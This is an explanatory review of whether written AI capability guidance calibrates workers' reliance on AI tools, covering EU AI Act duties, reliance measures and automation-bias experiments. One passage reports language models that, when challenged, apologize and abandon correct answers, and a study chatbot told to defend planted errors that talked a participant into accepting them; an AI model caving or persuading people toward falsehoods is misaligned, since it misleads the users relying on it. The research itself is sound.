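# Do written capability guidelines calibrate workers' reliance on AI tools?

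## What written AI guidance tells staff and how it is supposed to work

Written capability guidance is text in which an organization tells its staff what an AI tool can and cannot do, and when to check its output. It may be a policy, a one-page guide or a chapter in a handbook. Employers issue it hoping that people who know where a tool fails will check its work there and spend less time checking elsewhere.

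Suppose a contracts clerk at a manufacturing firm has read in her company's AI guide that the firm's chatbot is good at summarizing documents but sometimes gets figures, dates and legal references wrong. The chatbot is built on a large language model, which is software that generates text after training on vast amounts of it. One busy afternoon she uploads a forty-page supply contract and asks how much notice the firm must give to end the deal. The chatbot answers sixty days, under clause 14. She can accept the answer, ignore it and ask the legal department, or check it by reading clause 14 and two later amendments, which would take perhaps fifteen minutes. Her request is both for a summary, which the guide lists as a strength, and for a figure, which it lists as a weakness.

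### The terms

What the clerk does with the answer is her reliance. Her trust is an attitude, and the two can come apart: she may distrust the assistant and still paste in its answer because the letter has to go out at four. Her reliance is calibrated when she accepts output that is right and rejects output that is wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, call this "appropriate reliance" and set out the possibilities in a grid, which looks like this for the clerk:

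| | She accepts "sixty days" | She rejects "sixty days" |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty days is right | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance: she pays again for an answer she already had |
| An amendment made it ninety | Overreliance: the firm gives notice too late | Calibrated reliance |

The grid assumes that an answer is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. As Passi and colleagues point out, generated text is often partly right, and often nobody has a correct answer to check it against. They suggest that a standard from the researchers Fok and Weld may suit such tools better. Under that standard, reliance is appropriate when the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. If a person gets a task right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, a person who is unsure is right to go with the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is also about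 as much as a written guide can offer, because its author can describe how the tool tends to do on a kind of task but can't know in advance whether a particular answer will be wrong.

A worker could reduce her overreliance on AI in two ways. One is general caution, which means rejecting more of everything. A clerk who rejects one answer in three at random will avoid a third of the errors but also lose a third of the good answers. The other is discrimination, the skill of telling right output from wrong. Employers presumably want a guide to improve discrimination, but researchers need particular measures to distinguish it from caution.

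Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. If an AI assistant gives a contract's notice period as sixty days when it is ninety, and a clerk puts sixty in the calendar, she makes a commission error. If she asks the assistant to list any unusual terms, and it lists four but leaves out a clause that renews the contract every January, she makes an omission error by looking no further. A guide that only tells staff to verify the assistant's output does little about om

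issions, because the missing clause does not appear in that output.

### Permissions, capabilities and checks

Guidance documents combine three kinds of content that work in different ways. Permission rules specify which tools staff may use and what data they may enter. Capability statements describe what a tool does well and badly. Checking duties require staff to take an action, such as comparing every quotation with its source.

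The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has examples of each, although it addresses organizations and not clerks. The European Commission's online text of the Act includes a permission rule in *Article 26*, under which a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database "shall not use that system". High-risk systems are those subject to stricter rules under the Act, such as remote biometric identification. *Article 13* requires capability statements from the makers of these systems, who must describe their "capabilities and limitations of performance". *Article 14* imposes a checking duty. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a remote biometric match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

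The clerk can obey a permission rule before she sees any output, and obeying it doesn't help her judge whether sixty days is correct. A checking duty can catch the error even if she thinks the assistant is infallible, provided she does the check properly. Only the capability statement works by changing her judgment, which makes it the most delicate of the three. It is also easy to overlook, because a worker who never pastes customer data into the wrong chatbot may feel that she has followed the guide, and she has followed most of it. If a firm hands out a document containing all three and errors fall, researchers can't tell which part caused the drop.

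Guidance also differs from its main alternatives in timing. The clerk read the guide weeks ago, whereas the alternatives reach her while she works. A warning might be a line under the chat box about possible mistakes. A reliability signal indicates how likely a particular output is to be right; some designs highlight the words that the model scored as improbable. Friction is a required step, delay or effort before she can use the output, as when the software withholds the answer until she has opened clause 14.

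### From the text to the decision

Explanations of why a handbook paragraph might change what staff do usually start with Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on automated systems. People often rely on automation inappropriately, and Lee and See explain this mainly in terms of trust. When a system is too complex, or its situations too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely, people let trust guide how much they rely on it. They form that trust by reasoning from what they know, by analogy (roughly, treating the tool as one of a familiar kind), and through feeling. Lee and See argue that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do, so that people rely on it appropriately.

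A capability statement is meant to work mostly by the analytic route, giving the worker a fact about the tool's performance to reason from. But the tool's quick, polished prose affects her feelings every day, while she read the guide only once.

Well-placed trust does not by itself change a decision. For the line about figures and dates to affect what the clerk decides that afternoon, she must have read it and believed it, remember it at the right moment, and recognize that it applies to the question in front of her. Then she must act on it, which requires both the means to check and a reason to do so. Any of these steps can fail, and the failures look different.

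A worker who never read the guide behaves just like a colleague who never received one, even if she ticked a box to confirm receipt. Completion records don't show how often this happens, but surveys can give some idea.

Disbelief is harder to spot. A staff member may have read that the assistant gets dates wrong, used it forty times since without noticing a mistake, and concluded that the guide is out of date or is just legal caution. Her experience is weak evidence, because she would count any errors she missed as successes. But she could be right, since a statement that was accurate when it was written may no longer be. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why it is hard to explain clearly how current AI models operate: they can do a wide and changing range of tasks, their competence varies from task to task, and their output depends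 on the wording of the request and partly on chance. Staff can also take a warning too far. A clerk who reads "sometimes gets figures wrong" as "cannot be trusted" will under-rely on the tool and stop using it for work it does well.

A worker who forgets to apply a line of guidance checks carefully in the week after the briefing and less carefully in the months that follow, though she could still recite the line if asked.

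Recognition seems to be the step most likely to fail with a general-purpose assistant. Guide writers sort tasks into categories in advance, but workers have to recognize which category each piece of their work belongs to. A worker may sincerely check every obvious date in the letters she drafts and still miss the sixty-day notice period because it was a figure inside a summary. Bansal and colleagues note that even with small, special-purpose models, it can be difficult to describe an AI system's abilities in terms that users understand. The problem gets worse with AI agents, systems that carry out a job in many steps using other software, because a single request may include steps from both the "good at" and "bad at" lists, most of them out of the worker's sight.

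The last step is for the clerk to act on the guide's warning. She may recognize the sort of answer it described and still send the letter unchecked, because checking takes fifteen minutes and perhaps nobody has ever thanked her for it. Or she may be unable to check, if the amendments are in a folder she cannot open or in language she cannot follow. Passi and colleagues describe how the volume of generated text makes verification harder, and how people fall back on judging accuracy by fluency, length and speed. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a poor substitute for checking, because it could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The same review cites research in which language models, when challenged, often apologized wrongly and changed their answers. In its example, a model correctly locates the Taj Mahal, then changes its answer to Australia.

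The losses compound across the five steps. If, for illustration, four in five of the people who reach each step get past it, about 33 in every 100 who received the guide (0.8⁵) end up checking the answer they ought to check. The problem doesn't depend on that exact rate. An accurate, well-written guide can work fairly well at every step and still fail to affect most of the decisions it was meant for.

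A worker can skip the recognition step, learn from the guide only that the tool makes mistakes, and become warier of everything it produces. Overreliance then falls, which makes the guide look successful even though it has only made the worker more cautious in general.

When experimenters show people a capability statement minutes before a task, they largely ensure that people read and remember it. A good result therefore doesn't show how well the same statement would work in a handbook, which staff may not read or remember.

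Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, written for people who build AI products, also treats information as only part of the remedy. Its three goals are to give users a realistic picture of the system, including "what kinds of mistakes it might make, and how often", to signal when they should verify, and to make verifying easier. The last two help users recognize when to check and then do it. Microsoft adds that overreliance "isn't a solved problem" and that many of the remedies can backfire.

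### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. In its original form, it required providers (organizations that develop AI systems) and deployers (organizations that use them in their work) to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

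In its May 2025 questions and answers on the original duty, the European Commission advised that in many cases relying on a system's instructions, or asking staff to read them, "might be ineffective and insufficient". The Commission also said that training should cover the risks of common generative tools, such as hallucination (fluent statements that are false), according to the National Law Review's summary.

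Lawmakers have since softened the duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 4 with effect from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, taking into account what staff already know and the context in which they will use the system. A written guide could plausibly count as one such measure. Providers and deployers do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The stated reason for the change is that a strict duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller ones in particular. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of compliance. It already keeps a public collection of literacy practices, with a disclaimer that inclusion implies neither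 endorsement nor evaluation and that copying a listed practice creates no presumption of compliance.

The Act requires more for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did not change the relevant wording. Under Article 13, instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the accuracy a deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. This is far more exact than saying a tool "sometimes gets figures wrong". But the instructions are for the deployer, so someone in the organization still has to explain them to the staff who use the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to those instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support.

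Article 14 requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its "capacities and limitations" and can disregard or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Of the steps in the chain, the article covers understanding and the power to act well, but motive less well. A person can know that people over-rely on machines and still do it, and the article sets no test of whether overseers catch wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context includes deadlines, for example, which the company that built the software does not control.

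The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The clerk's contract assistant would very probably not count as high-risk, so her employer would only have to meet Article 4's AI literacy requirement. The European think tank interface reports "no published evidence" that any AI literacy program, public or private, does what that article requires.

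## How to tell whether reliance is calibrated

To find out whether a guide works, an evaluator has to look separately at how staff respond to the AI tool's right answers and its wrong ones. The most convenient measures combine the two, which can hide large differences between them.

Suppose the contracts clerk asks her chatbot 100 questions and 80 of its answers are right. When she rejects an answer, she works out her own. To keep the counting simple, assume that she replaces every wrong answer she rejects with a right one, and every right answer she rejects with a wrong one. The table shows what she does before any guidance, after a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and with a good reliability signal that marks the doubtful answers.

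| | Before guidance | After a general warning | With a good reliability signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts (of 80) | 76 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers she accepts (of 20) | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| All answers she accepts | 92 | 80 | 84 |
| Correct outcomes | 80 | 76 | 88 |

The warning reduced her accepted errors from 16 to 12, but she also rejected eight more good answers, so she had fewer correct outcomes than with no guidance. The signal halved her accepted errors without leading her to reject any more good answers.

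### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Trust is easy to measure with a short questionnaire, but Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, warns against using it as a proxy for what people do. For instance, people will ignore even automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier research and found that the correlation between trust in automation and dependence on it was quite low on average. In an experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable for some participants and less reliable for others. Participants' dependence on the automation changed with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not.

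Questionnaire answers match behavior better in some studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.43) between people's ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed the AI's advice, although the ratings explained only 18% of the variation. Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show whether reliance is calibrated. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its right advice but less likely to resist its wrong advice. An employer who sees trust fall after issuing a guide therefore can't tell from that alone whether workers are accepting less right advice or resisting more wrong advice.

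Average agreement is nearly as easy to collect, since software can count how often staff keep the AI's answers, but it can match the AI's accuracy even when reliance is poorly calibrated. After the warning, the clerk accepts 80 of 100 answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, yet only 76 of her outcomes are correct. If she had accepted 80 answers at random, her agreement rate would have been the same, but only about 68 outcomes would have been correct. Agreement also includes answers she would have reached without the chatbot, and those don't show whether she relied on it.

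Final accuracy matters to the employer, but it depends heavily on the tool. Before any guidance, the clerk gets 80 outcomes right, the same as if she had accepted everything unread. If the vendor improves the chatbot, her accuracy could rise even as she stops checking. Accuracy is still the most common objective measure in the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance, of which 16 reported accuracy. All but two of the 22 used novices, such as crowd workers, instead of people with relevant expertise.

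### Caution and discrimination

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate general caution from discrimination. Let H be the share of right answers that a person accepts and F the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the two formulas:

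d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The statistic d′ measures how well a person distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The statistic c measures general caution, with higher values meaning more caution.

Before guidance, the clerk accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.80. After the warning, she accepts 85% and 60%, and d′ is 0.78. She is more cautious, with c rising from −1.24 to −0.64, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the reliability signal, she accepts 95% and 40%, and d′ rises to about 1.9. Her c also rises, to −0.70, because she rejects 16 answers instead of the original 8. An evaluator who looked only at c would have trouble telling the signal's effect from the warning's.

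Benk and Miller used the formulas to find a change in people's judgments that accuracy scores did not show. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some of them with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. H and F were calculated from whether participants said the theme was present, not from whether they accepted the AI's advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was present, which changed the mix of errors they made. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling when the theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed before saying so.

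Combined scores can mislead in a similar way. If most of the advice is right, people can raise their overall share of appropriate decisions just by accepting more of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised that share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

More caution can be worthwhile. The warning led the clerk to accept four fewer errors but reject eight more correct answers, so it helps overall if accepting an error does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. That is probably true for notice periods, since a missed deadline might tie the firm to a supplier for another year, but probably not for the wording of an internal newsletter. The employer should also count the time the clerk spends on the 12 extra answers she rejects,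 which is three hours at 15 minutes each. The signal is better than the warning however harmful each kind of error is, because it leaves her with fewer of both.

### Starting from a first answer

Many researchers ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and then let them revise. This shows what the advice changed. For numerical answers they often use the weight of advice, which Campagner et al. (2026) define as:

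Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If the clerk guesses a delivery will take 40 days, the chatbot predicts 60 and she settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 20 days toward its prediction. The weight of advice is therefore 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Zero means she ignored the advice and one means she adopted it. The formula doesn't account for whether 60 was right, so researchers have to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice.

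Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built correctness into a pair of measures:

Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was first right and the AI was wrong

A person who always told correct AI advice from incorrect advice would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on herself.

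In a test of the measures, 199 people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlighting and 38.9% with it. Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 71.9% and 69.5%, and neither did average trust, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. A trust questionnaire would therefore have missed the effect on AI reliance.

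Without highlighting, participants switched their answers 30% of the time when the advice was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. This suggests that they were mostly sticking to their first answers, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

Self-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of AI reliance. When one goes up and the other goes down, people may simply have become more or less willing to accept advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice than explanations that only pointed to features of the case did, but participants who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice.

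Low discrimination seems to be common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. By the formula above, those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people could not tell right advice from wrong well enough and also relied on the AI too little overall.

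Asking people for a first answer may change how they see the advice, as *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* acknowledges. It also doesn't fit much everyday use of chatbots. The clerk who asked about the notice period, for example, had no idea what it was, so she had no first answer to give.

### Physicians and a chatbot with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) applied Schemmer's measures to professionals. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA, a language-model assistant that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Before deciding whether to revise an answer, they rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's response.

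Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which sounds like a clear success. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%. So the physicians did discriminate, switching to CORA's answer far more often when it was right than they gave up their own when it was wrong (d′ is about 0.7). But they still lost about a third of the cases on each side. The citations made a large difference:

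| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw at least one citation as supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Saw no citation as supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians accepted far more of CORA's advice, both right and wrong, when a citation seemed to support it. They had some reason to: on the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Apparent support was informative on average, but it misled physicians in the cases where they most needed help. A cited passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage may be more dangerous than no support.

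The self-reliance figures are based on only 48 decisions, because CORA was seldom wrong when a physician was right. The study also doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference, because the physicians judged the citations themselves instead of being randomly assigned good or bad ones. Evaluators of any fairly accurate tool will have few errors to study. They can add more wrong answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did by choosing reviews so that an AI with 86% accuracy was right on only half of them, but then participants work with a less accurate tool than the real one.

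These two measures still leave out some harm. The physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. By subtraction, the other six changes came after CORA had confirmed the right answer, and neither measure counts them.

### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

The counts in the physician study also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians would have scored higher by always copying it, so in one sense they relied on it too little, even though the paper's title warns of false reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already noticed this contradiction in earlier research, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People who do worse with an AI than the AI does alone seem to under-rely on it, yet researchers often attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which they call overreliance.

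Their solution is to treat reliance as a rate: how often a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from her own. They then ask how much she loses because the rate is wrong, and how much because she follows the AI in the wrong cases. This takes four scores:

- R∅, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the human.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal reasoner who has the same information and chooses between the two answers case by case.
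- Rm is the score of an ideal reasoner who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases for it.
- B is the real person's score.

Reliance loss is (R − Rm) ÷ (R − R∅), and discrimination loss is (Rm − B) ÷ (R − R∅).

For the clerk, R∅ is 80, because she could get 80 outcomes correct by accepting everything. If an ideal reasoner could spot every error, R would be 100. (This is generous because real errors are partly random, and Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower estimate.) Before guidance, she accepts 92 answers. An ideal reasoner who had to accept 92 would accept all 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and get 88 outcomes correct. So the clerk loses 12 outcomes to misplaced reliance and 8 to poor discrimination, or 0.6 and 0.4 after dividing by 20, the difference between R and R∅.

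After the warning she accepts 80 answers, the ideal number, so her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is 1.2, because 12 of those 80 answers are wrong. The warning has corrected how often she relies on the tool but left her worse off. With the signal, her reliance loss is 0.2 and her discrimination loss is 0.4. Her discrimination loss was also 0.4 before guidance, although her d′ has more than doubled since then. Discrimination loss also depends on how many answers she rejects. Before guidance she rejected only eight, so she had little opportunity to reject correct answers by mistake, and her poor discrimination caused less loss.

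Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments. In one, published by Gagan Bansal and others in 2021, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the experimenters suspected that explanations had led to overreliance. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust it less would have barely improved their performance. In another experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

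### Signs in the interaction log

All of these measures need an answer key, which employers rarely have for everyday work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers gave 77 participants a chatbot with planted errors and three tasks: ranking survival gear, summarizing an article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting. The researchers scored overreliance by how much the planted errors affected each person's final work, then searched the logs for patterns associated with high or low scores.

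They found five patterns. In the trip task, people with high overreliance pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. People with low overreliance pasted less and sometimes revised what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then worked alone. In the summary task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while others corrected particular words. The last and most surprising pattern was that some people paused, questioned the chatbot's answer, and then accepted it anyway. One participant said they had discussed the disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me".

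An employer could log such behavior without knowing the right answers, but judging staff by it would be risky. Pasting a correct paragraph unedited looks the same in a log as pasting an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues note that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same patterns, and that they had too little data to build a predictive model. They also planted errors in every task and told the chatbot to defend them, so the study couldn't show how people handle entirely correct output.

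## Early experiments with pilots and machine operators

From the 1990s, psychologists studied whether instructions and training could curb overreliance, largely using cockpit and control-room aids that flag a problem and recommend a response. Participants usually heard the instructions shortly before the task and could check the aid against reliable instruments on the same screen, so these experiments tested instruction under favorable conditions.

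### Instructions in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the plane passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right.

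On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for students working alone, because the aid was usually right.

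These students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. An accurate capability statement would have raised their opinion of it. Students who gave higher estimates of its rate of wrong instructions made fewer errors, but that may be because they checked more and so noticed more of its failures. The students who felt most strongly that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which is one reason to try making people accountable for their decisions, as other experiments have.

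Skitka then tested whether better instructions would help. This time 144 students took part, half as many crews of two as there were students in pairs, giving 48 pairs and 48 people working alone. All of them heard that the aid was good but imperfect. Beyond that, they got one of three briefings:

- The first group heard that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges.
- The second heard that they must check every instruction.
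- The third heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, and also had orders to check every instruction.

The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59, which is still more than 40%. Skitka reports that the third group did significantly better than both of the others. The gap between the first and third groups is about three times its standard error (a measure of how much it could vary by chance), so it is probably real. The gap between the second and third is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it is hard to say how much the lesson about bias added to the order to check.

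No briefing had a significant effect on omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, although the third briefing had told people to keep watching the instruments when the aid was silent. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same split between the two kinds of error. One plausible reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but when the aid misses an event they get no cue and have to catch it by scanning the gauges while busy with the joystick.

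Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference to either kind of error. Because it appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, it couldn't help anyone tell them apart. Working in pairs made no difference either. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, although it had no solo pilots for comparison.

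Skitka's results for the three briefings cover only the twelve events on which the aid failed. They don't show whether the third group also started ignoring correct instructions, so general caution could explain some of the drop in commission errors. It seems unlikely to explain all of the drop in this task, since anyone who looked at the gauges could see which instructions were right.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

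A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried showing people failures instead of only describing them. Its participants, mostly engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which disappeared after ten seconds. This let the researchers measure exactly how much each person checked.

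In the group's first experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, some trainees saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But when the aid reported no fault, they checked no more than the others and went on assuming that nothing was wrong.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey warned 24 students, one of whom they later excluded, that a diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in practice, and the experimenters gave feedback so that nobody overlooked the misses. For the other half, it worked perfectly in practice. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning,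 80% failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice.

Three faults later the aid missed another, and by then the difference between the groups had almost vanished, with 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failing to notice the fault. The warned students seem to have learned from one real miss what they had not learned from the briefing.

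The practice made no difference with the last fault, which came with a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, split almost equally between the two groups. Both groups had been checking only about 60% of the relevant readings. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function of an aid, because people don't generalize from one kind of failure to another. They see some benefit in this narrow distrust, since a person who distrusts only the faulty function can go on using the others. For employers, this means that showing staff made-up citations, for example, might not lead them to check a summary for missing clauses.

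The effect on commission errors appeared in a larger experiment. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 students worked with an aid that gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of them had already encountered a wrong diagnosis at the beginning. Two of those 44 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that all the students had been warned to check every diagnosis before confirming it, so the difference between the groups came from experience in addition to that warning.

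Some of the students worked with the aid for two hours. An early failure sharply lowered their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as their trust returned. Students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference is small, and much smaller than the one in errors.

The errors help to explain this. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings. The other five had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the aid. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four of the five could not report it correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was far too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".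 The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not clearly explain why. With so few errors, the proportions are rough, but they suggest that employers who measure checking by whether staff opened the source document could overestimate how well staff check.

The Berlin training would also be hard to copy in an office. In the simulator, the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair, so anyone who had missed the mistake soon found out. The contracts clerk may not learn of a mistake for months, so someone would have to recreate for her the experience that made the students careful.

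### Explaining errors can increase reliance

A person who sees an aid fail can also give up on it too soon. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found this in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of the terrain around Fort Sill, an army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

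The exception was students who were told why the aid might make mistakes. They trusted it more and relied on it more. When the aid was good, this kept them from dismissing useful advice after seeing a few errors. But the explanation also increased their reliance when the aid wasn't good enough to justify it.

This result matters for written guidance because the explanation was about the aid's weaknesses. Dzindolet and colleagues found that learning how the aid fails made people less wary of it rather than more. A likely reason is that an error with a known cause is less alarming than an unexplained one. A person who sees the aid miss an obvious soldier may wonder what else it gets wrong, unless she already knows why it makes that mistake.

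In signal detection terms, the explanation seems to have made people less cautious whether or not the aid was good. People can know why an aid errs without knowing which slides it will get wrong. The same could happen with a guide that says a chatbot misstates figures because it composes likely text instead of looking numbers up. That information is useful if it leads the clerk to open the contract whenever she sees a figure, but if she only feels that she understands the tool, she may rely on it more than before.

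The Berlin students responded to failure by checking more, while the students at Cameron lost trust in their aid and risked using it too little. The tasks may explain the difference. In the life-support simulator, students who doubted the aid could check the readings. In the camouflage task, they could only look for themselves and guess, and their guess might be worse than the aid's answer. If this is right, a guide that warns staff about errors will help more with questions they can check than with questions they can't.

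### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams.

Taken literally, the verdict is consistent with every experiment above, because no briefing or exercise eliminated the errors. But Skitka's third briefing and the Berlin exercises each reduced some errors, so the verdict doesn't mean that training has no effect.

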